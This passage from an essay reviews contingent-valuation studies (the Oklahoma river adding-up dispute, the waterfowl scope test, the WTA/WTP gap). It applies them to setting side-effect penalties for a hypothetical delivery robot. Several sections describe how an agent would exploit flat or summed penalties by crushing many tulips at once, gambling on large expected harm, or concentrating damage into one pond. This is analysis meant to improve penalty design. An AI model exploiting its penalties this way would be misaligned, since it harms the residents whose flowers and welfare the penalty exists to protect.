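When people are compensated for a series of losses, they require more for each later loss rather than less, because fewer substitutes remain and the earlier compensation has made them richer. Losing the last flower bed on an estate is worse than losing one of three. Carson finds some irony in critics citing falling prices as a reason to keep surveys out of oil-spill cases, where compensation is the correct measure and prices should rise.

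Kahneman and Knetsch objected that if order has such large effects, whoever writes the list can produce almost any value. Carson and Hanemann accept this and compare it to politics, where controlling the agenda is a well-known form of power. A robot's designer can choose the order somewhat less arbitrarily, because the damage itself happens in a particular order. If a robot has already flattened the tulips, the relevant price for the roses is the price with the tulips gone.

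### The argument over an Oklahoma river

Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015), in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, describe their study as the first adding-up test to use both incremental parts and questions designed to encourage truthful answers. They adapted a survey from a pollution case about the Illinois River system and Tenkiller Lake in Oklahoma. They split a package of water improvements into four parts and surveyed five groups, one about the whole package and one about each part. Each person said whether they would pay a single amount, which was one of six ranging from $10 to $405.

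Respondents valued the four parts at a total of $610 but the whole at only $201. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that either the survey had not drawn out truthful answers or people's true preferences do not fit standard economic theory.

Whitehead objected first to the design. As he understood it, the survey did not tell people that earlier parts were already in place and paid for, so each group had priced its part alone. In that case the study had measured V(A) + V(B) and so on, which theory predicts will add up to more than the value of the whole. Desvousges and colleagues maintain that their survey did convey the necessary information. Whitehead says he asked twice for the questionnaire and never received it, so the two sides still dispute what respondents were told, and the whole test depends on that.

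Whitehead also objected to the data. Support should fall as the cost rises, but in the group voting on the whole package, 61 per cent would pay $45 and 69 per cent would pay $80. Small groups probably explain some of this, since on average only 33 people saw each amount. Desvousges and colleagues had used an estimator that merges neighbouring amounts whenever support rises with cost. Whitehead tried three others, and the parts exceeded the whole by $168, $187 and $680. Only the last gap was statistically significant, and he counted the other two as passes. That is generous, because an imprecise study can miss a real gap and the parts came out larger every time.

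In their 2020 reply, which *Shots fired* quotes at length, Desvousges and colleagues listed twelve mistakes and said that adding up failed in every valid model once they had corrected them. One was that Whitehead had added medians. Suppose three residents value the roses at $0, $1 and $9, and the tulips at $9, $1 and $0. Each median is $1, so the medians add up to $2, but the residents' totals are $9, $2 and $9, and the median total is $9. A designer who adds up median prices for separate harms would make the same error.

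Whitehead also mistakenly took overlapping confidence intervals for the whole and for the parts to mean that the two did not differ significantly. Two estimates of $100 and $130, each with a standard error of $10, have overlapping intervals even though they differ significantly at the usual 5 per cent level.

Whitehead conceded this second error in 2024. He also argued that his intervals had been wrong, because they assumed that errors were equally likely in both directions. Using simulated intervals, he put the value of the whole between $234 and $2,062. The sum of the parts, $1,114 in the same type of model, falls inside that range, so he still could not reject adding up.

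A range that wide is consistent with almost any answer. The central estimate for the whole was about $434, so the parts together were valued at about two and a half times as much. Whitehead's broader conclusion that the data are too poor to support any test is more convincing than his claim that they pass this one. Desvousges and colleagues had pointed out that many of Whitehead's own data sets show the same irregularities, and he replied that they do, but mostly to a lesser degree.

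The choice of estimator still matters. In *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) re-examined 120 data sets and repeated 52 comparisons between groups. They found that 60 per cent of the differences were significant at the 10 per cent level with the estimator that Desvousges and colleagues had relied on, but only 37 per cent were with a common alternative. They warn against relying on a single method, and their findings suggest that the original failure may have been less certain than it looks.

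Bishop and Boyle (2021), in *On Adding-Up as a Validity Criterion for Stated-Preference Studies*, ask whether the adding-up test is fair. They accept that it follows from standard theory, but note that it needs more assumptions about preferences than simpler tests do and demands more of respondents. It may also weaken respondents' belief that the survey will affect a real decision. For example, residents may find it hard to believe in a vote about tulips if they must first pretend they have already paid for the roses.

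These are good reasons not to dismiss every survey that fails. They are less reassuring to someone designing an agent, because adding separate penalties is valid only if the separate prices add up, whether or not there is a fair way to test this with the people who named them.

### Two harms on one shortcut

Suppose the delivery robot's shortcut crushes some flowers and leaves ruts in the grass. One group of residents prices the crushed flowers, and its answers imply a total of $4 for the estate. Another group prices the ruts, also at $4. A third group prices the flowers and ruts together, at $4.50. The shortcut still saves $5.

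| How the designer sets the penalty | Penalty per crossing | Effect of the shortcut on the robot's score | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the two single prices | $8.00 | −$3.00 | Pavement |
| Uses the price for both harms | $4.50 | +$0.50 | Flower bed |

The robot would avoid the bed under the penalty from one questionnaire and cross it under the penalty from the other, even if the same residents answered both as carefully as they could. Surveying more people would make each penalty more precise but would not remove the difference between them.

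To find out which penalty is right, the designer needs the price of the ruts once the flowers are crushed. If a fourth group says 50 cents, the $4.50 is coherent. Perhaps residents mind the corner being spoiled at all, and the ruts add little after the flowers are crushed. The $8 penalty then counts much of the same loss twice, and the robot should take the shortcut.

If the fourth group says $4, the coherent total is $8, and the people who priced both harms were probably reacting to the general idea of a damaged bed, much as Kahneman and Knetsch's respondents may have reacted to the general idea of a good cause. An answer in between would still reveal an inconsistency, but it could decide the route if the designer trusts the prices given in sequence, because any price above $1 for the ruts takes the total past $5 and keeps the robot on the pavement.

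Adding the prices of harms valued alone can also make a penalty too small. If the estate has two flower beds, residents might value the loss of either one at $4 while the other survives, but the loss of both at $12, because there would be no flowers left. The summed penalty is $8, so a robot that could save $10 by destroying both beds would do it. A survey about either bed should therefore state what happens to the other.

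### Hundreds of side effects and separate labellers

An agent that works in a home or on a computer may have hundreds of possible side effects. If a different labeller prices each one, every labeller treats a single harm as if it were the only one. Carson and Hanemann note that the amounts people would pay for many separate goods can add up to more than some people's incomes. A penalty that adds up separately priced harms could similarly rule out almost any useful action that has many minor effects.

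The error can also change which harms the agent causes. Suppose one route causes twenty small harms that labellers price at 30 cents each, and another causes a single harm priced at $5.50. The penalties total $6 and $5.50, so the agent takes the second route. If people would price the twenty small harms at $2 as a group, it has chosen the route they consider worse.

The penalty also depends on how finely the designer divides up the harms. Suppose residents would name about $4 for damage to "the flower bed" and also about $4 for damage to any one kind of plant in it. The penalty for damaging a bed with five kinds of plant is then about $4 if the designer asks about the whole bed, or $20 if the designer asks about each kind separately and adds the answers.

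The same thing can happen when money isn't mentioned. In Anand and Saisubramanian's method, a person labels a whole action, and "mild" becomes a penalty of 5. If crossing the bed counts as one action, the flowers and the ruts share one label, and the penalty may be 5. If the designer divides the crossing into two steps, one that crushes flowers and one that ruts the grass, two "mild" labels give a total penalty of 10 for the same damage. The penalty for the ruts can depend on the flowers only if the robot's state description records whether it has already crushed them.

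Testing every combination is infeasible. Two hundred side effects make 19,900 pairs, before counting larger sets. Even a single adding-up test that covers all two hundred in one order needs 201 groups of respondents. Whitehead suggests a minimum of more than 40 people for each cost amount, so with six amounts per group the test would need over 48,000 people.

A designer could instead identify the combinations of harms that the agent's likely routes would produce, ask people to price each combination as a package, and compare that price with the sum of the prices people give for its harms separately. Large gaps would show where the penalty needs terms for harms that occur together. People may overlook some of the harms in a package, so some groups would still have to price one harm assuming another has already occurred.

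Changing the answer format may reduce embedding. *Embedding Effects* reports an experiment in which people either named dollar amounts or made simple paired comparisons. Embedding was considerable in both formats, but much smaller with comparisons. This favours ordinal feedback, although ordinal feedback alone cannot set the size of a penalty. Paired comparisons that include money among the options might keep some of that advantage and provide a usable unit. Surveys can also show people the whole set of harms before asking them to price any part of it, though in Vancouver that order of questions produced the $14 figure.

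## Insensitivity to the size of a harm

Residents who would pay $4 to save one tulip may offer barely more to save a hundred. Economists call this *scope insensitivity*, where "scope" means the size of the harm. In a *scope test*, they tell one group of people about a small harm and another group about a larger harm of the same kind, then check whether the second group names a higher price. Scope insensitivity matters for a penalty because an agent often chooses how much damage to do, as well as whether to do any.

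### Birds in the oil ponds

*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports the best-known scope test. The team worked at the Research Triangle Institute, which Exxon had hired after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Team member Kevin Boyle later wrote that Exxon did not influence the choice of topics. However, the team kept its questions simple because it might have had to explain them to a judge or jury.

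The survey concerned migrating waterfowl that land on ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States and die. Respondents read about regulations that would require covers on the ponds, and said how much they would pay for them. The covers would prevent 2,000 deaths a year in one version of the questionnaire, 20,000 in another and 200,000 in a third. In all, 1,205 adults filled in a questionnaire at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. The team chose the place and the birds so that passive-use value would make up most of any answer. Carson gives the results, from which the last column follows:

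| Deaths prevented each year | Share of the bird population, as described to respondents | Average WTP | Median WTP | Average WTP per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1%" | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | "less than 1%" | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | "about 2%" | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

Boyle, Desvousges and colleagues (1994) published the experiment in a journal article, *An Investigation of Part-Whole Biases in Contingent-Valuation Studies*, and reported no statistically significant differences between the groups.

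A companion experiment with 1,607 people compared a plan to limit the damage from small oil spills with a plan that covered all spills. When people named their own amounts, they offered more on average for the small-spill plan. Carson objects that the questionnaire gave the broader plan a lower chance of preventing a large spill, which could have reduced the amounts people offered for it. Desvousges and colleagues concluded from both experiments that such surveys were not fit for assessing damages, though they accepted that they had not found the cause of the failure.

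The main objection to the bird study comes from the second column of the table. Arrow and colleagues note that people who read "much less than 1%" and "about 2%" may have judged the programmes to be essentially the same. If 200,000 birds are about 2 per cent of the population, there are about 10 million birds, and at least 98 per cent are safe from the ponds whatever happens. Someone who cares about the health of the population has little reason to distinguish between the three versions.

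The panel still had serious questions about the result. People had offered a substantial sum for the first 2,000 birds and almost nothing for the other 198,000, and the panel found it hard to explain this as a consistent set of choices.

Carson blames the setting and a few very large answers. After removing the most extreme answers, he fitted a line to the rest:

WTP = $47.48 + $8.48 × (percentage of birds saved)

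The slope is statistically significant, so people did respond to the number of birds. But the line implies they would pay $47 for covers that saved no birds, and only about $17 more to save 200,000 than to save 2,000. Carson concedes that even the trimmed averages don't rise steadily, and that the study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity.

David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people, who explained their reasoning aloud as they answered. The median offers were $25, $30 and $50. The averages were $84, $62 and $122, but after Carson dropped the two largest answers they were $54, $62 and $88, and so rose with the number of birds. People may have paid more attention to the number of birds with an interviewer in the room, although groups of about thirty are too small to be sure. The median offer still only doubled when the number of birds rose a hundredfold.

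### What the NOAA panel required, and how surveys have done

The panel listed five faults that would each make a survey's findings "unreliable", including "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult". It put the burden of proof on the survey's designers but didn't say how much responsiveness would be adequate.

In *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?*, Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1996) report the first survey to follow the panel's guidelines and include a formal scope test. NOAA funded it as part of a damage assessment in Southern California, where DDT and other chemicals off the coast were interfering with some animals' reproduction. Interviewers told 1,857 people that the problem affected bald eagles, peregrine falcons and two species of fish, all of which would recover in 50 years. They told another 953 people that it affected only the two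 fish species, which would recover in 15 years. In both versions, a clean-up programme would shorten recovery to five years, and people voted on whether to pay a stated tax for it.

At a tax of $10, 56 per cent voted for the larger programme and 36 per cent for the smaller one. At $215, the figures were 22 and 11 per cent. A cautious estimate of average willingness to pay was $63.24 for the larger programme and $34.02 for the smaller, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

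The survey passed the test, but people valued the larger programme only modestly more. It spared four species 45 years of harm each, or 180 species-years, while the smaller one spared two species 10 years each, or 20. By that rough measure, the benefit was nine times as large, but the amount people would pay less than doubled. Part of the increase may also reflect the kind of animal, since people may care more about bald eagles than about white croaker.

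Carson had already searched earlier surveys for comparisons between separate groups, and found over 30 studies in which people paid significantly more for the larger good. Nineteen involved goods with substantial passive-use value. He concluded that insensitivity is avoidable, and that the few studies that showed it tended to have small samples, poor descriptions, or methods such as telephone calls and mall surveys that don't hold people's attention.

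Two of the studies on Carson's list are Exxon-funded experiments that had originally reported failure. In one, Peter Diamond and colleagues asked about three wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. They tested whether the three sets of answers differed in any way and found no significant difference (p = 0.42). Carson and Nicholas Flores tested whether payments rose with acreage, a narrower question that needs less data, and found that they did (p = 0.01). The same survey asked about protecting all 57 wilderness areas in the region, and people offered $79 on average, compared with $29 for a single area with about a tenth of the land.

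The list disproves the claim that surveys always fail, but it can't show how often they pass, because Carson compiled it from successes. It also includes results significant at the 10 per cent level, and some of the surveys passed only in part. In one, people valued saving every horse farm in Kentucky less than saving three quarters of them.

Later evidence is more mixed. In 2025, Whitehead and colleagues re-examined 120 data sets, which allowed nine scope tests. With one widely used estimator, only four of the nine showed a significant difference at the 10 per cent level. Some of the failures may come from imprecise estimates. Whitehead and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which a single yes-or-no question failed the scope test, but a series of such questions, which gave more precise estimates, passed.

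Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians what they would pay to prevent an oil spill of one of four sizes in the Arctic. The amounts differed significantly only between a small spill (1,086 kroner) and a very large one (1,869 kroner). The response to size became clearer when they accounted for how likely people thought the prevention plan was to work, and when they excluded people whose answers to follow-up questions cast doubt on their valuations. They argue that a survey can fail a scope test and still be valid. That is fair, but a designer using these valuations to set penalties would have reliable evidence of a price difference between only two of the four sizes.

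### Measuring the response

A scope test gives a pass or a fail, and with a large enough sample even a tiny increase in price will pass. Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation*, therefore proposes measuring the size of the response with *scope elasticity*, the percentage change in stated value for a 1 per cent change in the size of the harm. For two harms of sizes Q₁ and Q₂ with prices V₁ and V₂, it is roughly

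E = ln(V₂ / V₁) / ln(Q₂ / Q₁)

An elasticity of 1 means that the price is proportional to the harm, so twice the harm has twice the price. At 0.5, twice the harm costs about 41 per cent more, and at 0 it costs no more. For the birds, the elasticity is

ln(88 / 80) / ln(200,000 / 2,000) = 0.095 / 4.605 ≈ 0.02

so doubling the number of deaths raises the price by about 1.4 per cent. Applying the formula to the other results gives:

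| Comparison | Increase in size | Increase in price | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, averages from the malls | 100 times | 1.10 times | 0.02 |
| Birds, Carson's line through the trimmed answers | 100 times | 1.35 times | 0.07 |
| Birds, medians from Schkade and Payne | 100 times | 2.00 times | 0.15 |
| Southern California, in species-years | 9 times | 1.86 times | 0.28 |
| One wilderness area or all 57, by acreage | 10 times | 2.76 times | 0.44 |

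Only the first of these comparisons is a clear failure, but all five elasticities are well below 1. They also depend on the unit used to measure the harm. Counting species instead of species-years would raise the Southern California figure to about 0.9. The Norwegian price rose by 72 per cent from the small spill to the very large one. The elasticity was about 0.24 if respondents thought the very large spill was ten times as bad as the small one, and about 0.78 if they thought it was twice as bad.

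Whitehead simulated the elasticities that simple models of willingness to pay would produce and found that all the survey estimates he examined fell within the likely range. A low elasticity can therefore be compatible with economic theory, but people still may not want an agent to act on a particular low elasticity.

### How an agent exploits a flat penalty

Suppose the residents' prices for tulips follow the same pattern as the prices for birds. Together they would pay $4 to save one tulip and $4.40 to save a hundred. The delivery robot has two shortcuts. One clips the corner of the flower bed, saves $3 and crushes one tulip. The other goes through the middle, saves $5 and crushes a hundred. The robot rejects the corner, which would lower its score by $1, and drives through the middle, which raises its score by 60 cents.

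If the robot is going to crush one tulip anyway, the other ninety-nine add only 40 cents to the penalty, so it will drive over them if steering around them would cost 50 cents in delay. The raw averages for the birds even fall by $2 between 2,000 deaths and 20,000, so an agent trained on them would improve its score by killing 18,000 more birds. A designer can prevent this by requiring that the penalty never fall as the harm grows, but the extra deaths would still add nothing to it.

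The problem is more serious when harms are uncertain, because a standard agent maximises its expected reward and so multiplies each penalty by the chance that the harm will happen. For example, one plan might be certain to kill 2,000 birds, while another has a 90 per cent chance of killing 200,000 and otherwise kills none.

| Plan | Expected deaths | Expected penalty at the survey's prices | Expected penalty at 4 cents a bird |
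|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 deaths for certain | 2,000 | $80.00 | $80 |
| 90% chance of 200,000 deaths | 180,000 | $79.20 | $7,200 |

At the survey's prices, the agent chooses the second plan, which kills ninety times as many birds on average. In general, when the penalty rises more slowly than the harm, an agent will accept a larger expected harm if it comes as a small chance of something very bad. Most people who worry about AI accidents would want the agent to accept a larger expected harm to avoid that chance.

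The agent can also lower its penalty by concentrating its damage. If the designer prices each pond of waste oil separately, ten small ponds that each kill 2,000 birds carry penalties totaling $800, while a single huge pond that kills 200,000 birds carries a penalty of $88. The agent therefore builds the huge pond, which kills ten times as many birds as the small ones would have.

In a decision process of the kind Anand and Saisubramanian use, the total penalty depends on whether the robot's state records earlier damage. If it doesn't, the robot incurs a $4 penalty for every tulip it crushes in a separate action, or $400 for a hundred, but only $4.40 if it flattens them all in one sweep. If the state does record earlier damage, and the designer penalizes only the increase, the total is $4.40 either way. The robot then has almost no reason to be careful after the first tulip.

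Severity labels can produce a flat penalty even when people are sensitive to size. Anand and Saisubramanian's method has no label above "severe", which carries a penalty of 10. If a person labels both the loss of one rare plant and the loss of a whole garden "severe", the robot receives the same penalty for each.

### Why the prices might be flat

The agent's behaviour is a mistake only if the flat prices misrepresent what people care about. One explanation for the flat prices, which Kahneman and colleagues argue for, is that people picture a single oil-soaked bird and price the feeling it gives them. Another is that people pay for the satisfaction of having helped, which can be much the same for a small programme and a large one. Under either explanation, the $80 and $88 answers are weak evidence of how much people value 2,000 and 200,000 birds.

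People may also doubt that a larger programme will work. Carson thinks this explains the Kentucky result, because saving every horse farm sounded implausible. Doubt is unlikely to explain much of the bird result. If 2,000 birds are worth $80 and each bird is worth the same, 200,000 are worth $8,000. For doubt alone to explain an offer of $88, people would have to give the larger programme about a 1 per cent chance of working while having full confidence in the smaller one, even though both consisted of putting covers on ponds.

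Small samples can explain why a difference isn't statistically significant, but they can make a large difference look small only by chance. The bird study had about 400 people per version. If their answers varied as much as those in Schkade and Payne's study, chance could have hidden a true rise in price of around $35 between the smallest and largest programmes, but it is very unlikely to have hidden a doubling.

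The remaining possibility is that people really do care little about additional deaths. Arrow and colleagues point out that if people value the survival of species, even a considerable loss of birds doesn't matter to them as long as no species is in danger. But none of the three programmes would save a species, so this would explain a flat price close to zero, not one of about $80.

A flat $80 makes more sense if people object to the practice itself. Someone may think a company shouldn't leave open pits of oil where birds land, and be willing to pay about the same to stop it however many birds die. If so, the survey measured what people would pay to prevent the carelessness rather than the deaths. A designer could respect that view by penalizing the agent once for leaving ponds uncovered, but would still need a separate penalty for each bird killed.

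People sometimes have good reason to put a lower price on later changes than on earlier ones. In a survey Carson describes about Mono Lake in California, people valued a first rise in the water level highly and a second rise even more. They valued a third rise much less because it would topple many of the mineral towers the lake is famous for. The respondents were paying attention to what each change would do. Residents might have similar reasons for minding the first gap in a flower bed more than the tenth, if they enjoy an unbroken display.

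The price per unit of harm can also reasonably rise. The last thousand birds of a species matter more than a thousand out of 10 million, because losing them is irreversible. So a designer can't assume a proportional penalty is correct just because a flat one looks wrong.

### Whether a designer may impose proportionality

Proportionality needs no special justification when each victim of a harm has a separate claim. If a self-driving car splashes ten pedestrians, each of them can say what it would be worth to stay dry, and the designer can add up the answers. The total grows with the number of victims even if nobody feels ten times as strongly about ten splashed pedestrians as about one.

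This doesn't work for birds, which can't answer a survey, or for a shared flower bed, where the same residents lose something each time. A designer who multiplies a price per bird by the number of birds is adding a moral judgement that every bird counts equally. Many people would accept that judgement if asked, but it comes from the designer, not the survey answers. The designer should say so, for the same reason that Anand and Saisubramanian should say who chose the penalties of 5 and 10.

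Proportionality also doesn't determine the price per unit. The answers about 2,000 birds imply a value of 4 cents per bird per household, while the answers about 200,000 imply 0.044 cents, about 91 times less. The same choice arises with the tulips. At $4 each, a hundred tulips carry a penalty of $400, and the robot will do almost anything to avoid them. At 4.4 cents each, the price of the hundred divided by a hundred, the robot takes the corner shortcut for a penalty of less than five cents.

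Asking each person about several sizes would only make the prices look tidier, as Arrow and colleagues warned. Clearer pictures of the damage may help people take in the numbers. Where doubt remains, a designer can treat the elasticity as unknown and calculate the value at which the robot's decision would change. If one tulip is worth $4, the penalty for a hundred is

$4 × 100^E

which passes the $5 saving when E is about 0.05. Every elasticity in the earlier table except the first is above that, so the robot should stay out of the middle of the bed even if residents are far less sensitive to size than proportionality would require.

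That calculation uses the price of a single tulip. If the designer instead trusts the answer of $4.40 for a hundred tulips, the middle route raises the robot's score by 60 cents at any elasticity, so the robot never keeps to the pavement. The price of one tulip is then $4.40 / 100^E, where E is the elasticity. Below an elasticity of about 0.13 the robot drives through the middle, and above it the corner is the better shortcut. The designer therefore has to decide which of the two answers to trust before using the elasticity.

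## Paying to prevent a harm or being paid to accept it

Most of the prices so far have been what people would pay to prevent a harm. A designer could instead ask residents how much they would want to be paid to let the robot cross the flower bed, and they would probably name a larger sum. Suppose each of the forty households would pay 5 cents to prevent a crossing but would want 35 cents to allow one. The estate's willingness to pay (WTP) is then $2 and its willingness to accept (WTA) is $14. The shortcut saves $5, so a robot with a $2 penalty gains $3 by crossing. A robot with a $14 penalty would lose $9, so it stays on the pavement.

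### Two questions with two right answers

A consistent person can give different answers because she starts from a different position in each question. When the question is what she would pay, the robot is going to cross unless she stops it, so she starts with her money and no flowers. When the question is what she would accept, she starts with her money and the flowers. She is better off in the second position, and people who are better off may put a higher price on the same thing. Her income also limits what she can pay, whereas she can ask for any amount.

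It makes no difference to this argument whether the flowers are standing at the time of the survey. Doshi (2008), in *Making the Sale on Contingent Valuation*, distinguishes four versions of the question, which for the flower bed would be:

| | Residents have no right to the flowers | Residents have a right to the flowers |
|---|---|---|
| The bed is intact | What would you pay to stop the robot crossing it? | What would you accept to let the robot cross it? |
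| The bed is already flattened | What would you pay to have it replanted? | What would you accept to cancel the replanting you were promised? |

In standard theory, the two questions in each column have the same answer. The $2 and the $14 differ because of the residents' *entitlement*, meaning whether they have a right to the flowers.

### How large the gap is

In an early survey from 1974, duck hunters said they would pay $247 on average to save a marsh but would demand $1,044 to accept its loss, as Knetsch (1994) recounts in *Environmental Valuation*.

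Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, collected 45 studies of everything from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. For each of 201 experiments, they divided the average WTA by the average WTP. The mean ratio was 7.17, but the median was only 2.60, because a minority of experiments had very high ratios. They left out one result of 2,858, from a study of food contaminated with salmonella. The ratio depended heavily on what people were valuing:

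| What people valued | Mean WTA/WTP ratio | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Public and other non-market goods | 10.41 | 46 |
| Health and safety | 10.06 | 32 |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.92 | 59 |
| Lotteries | 2.10 | 25 |
| Receiving something sooner or later | 1.95 | 39 |

Many of the side effects that worry designers belong in the top two rows. Because the ratio differs between rows, a designer can't convert WTP to WTA by multiplying every price by seven. Suppose people would pay $2 to save a mug and $1 to avoid a small health risk. At the average ratios, they would want about $6 to give up the mug and about $10 to accept the risk. A robot that had to cause one of these harms would protect the mug under the WTP prices and the person's health under the WTA prices.

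Horowitz and McConnell found that the ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay did not differ significantly between experiments with real payments and those with hypothetical ones. They suspect that their average is too low for the goods with the highest ratios, because experiments in which people demand very large sums are less likely to be published.

*A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) found a lower average ratio of 3.28 overall, but 6.23 for environmental goods. Part of the drop may come from its use of logarithms, which reduce the influence of extreme ratios. It confirmed that the gap is larger for public goods and that hypothetical payments don't fully explain it. The gap was smaller in recent studies and among people experienced in valuing the good. Even a ratio of 2.6, the median in the older review, would raise the residents' $2 to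 $5.20, just enough to keep the robot off the flowers.

We also can't infer much about any one person from an average ratio. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, asked 4,000 American adults to buy and sell lottery tickets for real stakes. On average, people would sell a ticket for 90 per cent of its expected value but would pay only 68 per cent to buy one. The correlation between a person's two prices was about −0.1, so what someone would pay barely predicted what they would accept. Each person's buying prices for different tickets closely matched, as did their selling prices, so careless answers don't explain this result. Earlier, smaller studies found weak positive correlations, as did the student samples in this one.

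Nobody has shown that the same holds for damage to a garden. If it does, the residents who would pay the most to protect the flowers are not the ones who would demand the most to give them up. A designer who switches from asking what residents would pay to asking what they would accept would then change both the size of the penalty and whose views influence it most.

### Income and substitutes

The general pattern fits Hanemann's 1991 result that the gap can be large when nothing a person could buy would replace the good. *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Shogren, Shin and colleagues, 1994) found that the two prices converged for candy bars and coffee mugs, which are easy to replace, but that the gap persisted for a reduced health risk even after repeated rounds of trading. However, *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness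 to Accept* (Adamowicz, Bhardwaj and Macnab, 1993) found that offering a substitute narrowed the gap without removing it.

The explanation has more trouble with the size of the gap. Nobody can easily measure how well other things replace a public good, so Horowitz and McConnell (2000), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, tested it through income, using a relationship derived by the economist Robert Sugden. It works like this for the flower bed:

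1. A resident would accept 35 cents to allow a crossing. She is therefore equally happy with the flowers, or with 35 cents more and no flowers.
2. Suppose she has the extra 35 cents and no flowers. She would pay all 35 cents to get the flowers back, since that returns her to a position she likes equally well.
3. Without the extra 35 cents, she would pay only 5 cents.
4. So an extra 35 cents of income raises what she would pay by 30 cents, or 86 per cent of the extra money.

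In general, the share of any extra income that a person would spend on the good is approximately

1 − WTP / WTA

The formula also gives 86 per cent for the average ratio in the earlier review. For mugs with a ratio of 3, it implies that someone who won $100 would spend $67 of it on mugs. Horowitz and McConnell compared these figures with studies of how WTP varies with income. Those studies find that WTP rises by about 1 per cent at most when income rises by 1 per cent, whereas the gap implies a rise of at least 80 per cent.

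Income and substitutes therefore can't explain a gap of $2 to $14 for a few crushed flowers, though they could explain a gap for a harm so serious that preventing it would cost most of what a person has.

### Loss aversion and caution

Another explanation is *loss aversion*, the idea that losing something feels worse than gaining the same thing feels good. Let *G* be the value of gaining the flowers, and suppose that any loss counts λ times as much as an equal gain. A resident who sells the flowers loses them, so she demands λ·*G*. If she buys them, she loses money, so she pays only *G*/λ. The ratio is then

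WTA / WTP = λ·*G* / (*G*/λ) = λ²

λ would have to be about 2.6 to produce a ratio of 7. This assumes, as Whitfill and Slocum's second theorem does, that each extra dollar is worth the same to her.

Chapman and colleagues tested whether loss aversion causes the gap by also measuring how strongly people avoided gambles in which they could lose money. If it does, people who especially dislike such gambles should show a larger gap, but they didn't on any of three measures of loss aversion. A German study by Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann did find the expected link, using a physical object instead of lottery tickets. People may have a separate reluctance to lose objects or places, but Chapman's American results make it hard to treat the gap as a simple sign of loss aversion.

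Chapman and colleagues find that their data fit better with caution. Suppose a resident knows only that the flowers are worth between 5 and 35 cents a crossing to her. To avoid any risk of a bad deal, she won't pay more than 5 cents or accept less than 35. The gap may therefore come from uncertainty about what a thing is worth, which would explain why it is larger for unfamiliar things and smaller for people with experience. This also fits a point in *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity*, that nobody would pay more than $10 for a certain $10 or sell it for less.

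If caution is the main cause, the value of the flowers lies somewhere between $2 and $14. The designer could then narrow that range by giving residents experience, for example by letting the robot cross a small test patch for a week before asking them again.

### Misunderstanding the question

People may also haggle out of habit, naming a low price when they buy and a high one when they sell, even when the rules make this pointless. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap*, used procedures designed to prevent such misunderstandings and found no significant gap for mugs. But Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011), in a comment with the same main title, reported that the same procedures left a persistent gap for lotteries, both in new data and in data from the original study that Plott and Zeiler had not included in their paper. In their reply that year, Plott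 and Zeiler maintained that experimenters can turn the gap for ordinary goods "on and off" by changing the procedure. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) used the same main title and described their study in the subtitle as a failed replication.

Evidence about flower beds and wetlands is more useful to a designer than evidence about mugs. According to a 2020 working paper by Vossler, Bergeron and colleagues, 91 per cent of 45 earlier surveys that compared the two measures used only formats other than a single yes-or-no question. Most let people name their own price or bargain towards it, which gives them room to exaggerate. The team's own survey, about protecting wetlands in northern Quebec, asked each person for one yes-or-no vote and how far they thought the results would influence the government.

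The published version, *Revisiting the Gap between the Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (2023), reports a WTA/WTP ratio of between 4.8 and 6.5 for people who probably thought the survey would have no effect, and below 2 for people who probably thought it would have one. The working paper put the second ratio between 1.0 and 1.2, so the exact figure depends on the analysis. The two groups may also differ in how they feel about wetlands or the government.

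Even so, this is good evidence that poor questions caused much of the gap for public goods. A well-designed survey might find that the residents would pay $4 and accept $7. That gap is far smaller than the one between $2 and $14, but the $5 saving still lies between the two amounts.

### Why the NOAA panel asked people what they would pay

Arrow and colleagues acknowledged that willingness to accept (WTA) is the correct measure for damage that has already happened, since people had a clean coast before the spill. They still told survey designers to ask about willingness to pay (WTP), because it gives lower figures and was therefore the "conservative choice".

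Doshi argues that this advice conflicts with the purpose of the law. Damages are supposed to restore victims to their original position, or to make polluters bear the full cost of the harm so that they take care to avoid it. Both purposes assume that the victims had a right to the undamaged coast, and a court only hears people who can show that someone violated their rights. Asking what they would pay treats them as if they had no such right. Doshi adds that if awards based on WTA threatened to bankrupt companies, this might show that the industry was less sustainable than people thought. Knetsch objects to the word "conservative" because the underestimate may be large enough to encourage the damage that awards are meant to deter.

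Doshi also gives practical reasons for the panel's choice. Someone who doesn't expect to pay for the compensation through taxes has a strong incentive to demand a very large sum, and an interviewer can't check the figure against her income. One person could block a project by demanding enough. People also have little practice at selling, especially things like clean air. Doshi replies that they learn quickly in repeated experiments, but Horowitz and McConnell examined those experiments and found only mixed evidence that the gap closes.

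When someone can repair a harm, the cost of repair partly addresses the problem of enormous demands. If a gardener can fully restore the flower bed for $3, residents don't need $14 to be as well off as before. Doshi warns that repair may not cover everything, because people can mind the damage itself as well as the time they spend without the thing.

The panel's caution made some sense in court. It expected survey answers to be too high, and choosing the question that gets lower answers counteracts that, although nobody has shown that the two errors are the same size. In a robot's penalty, a figure that is too low leads to more damage, and the people harmed never agreed to the error. A designer who wants to be careful about side effects would rather set the penalty too high than too low.

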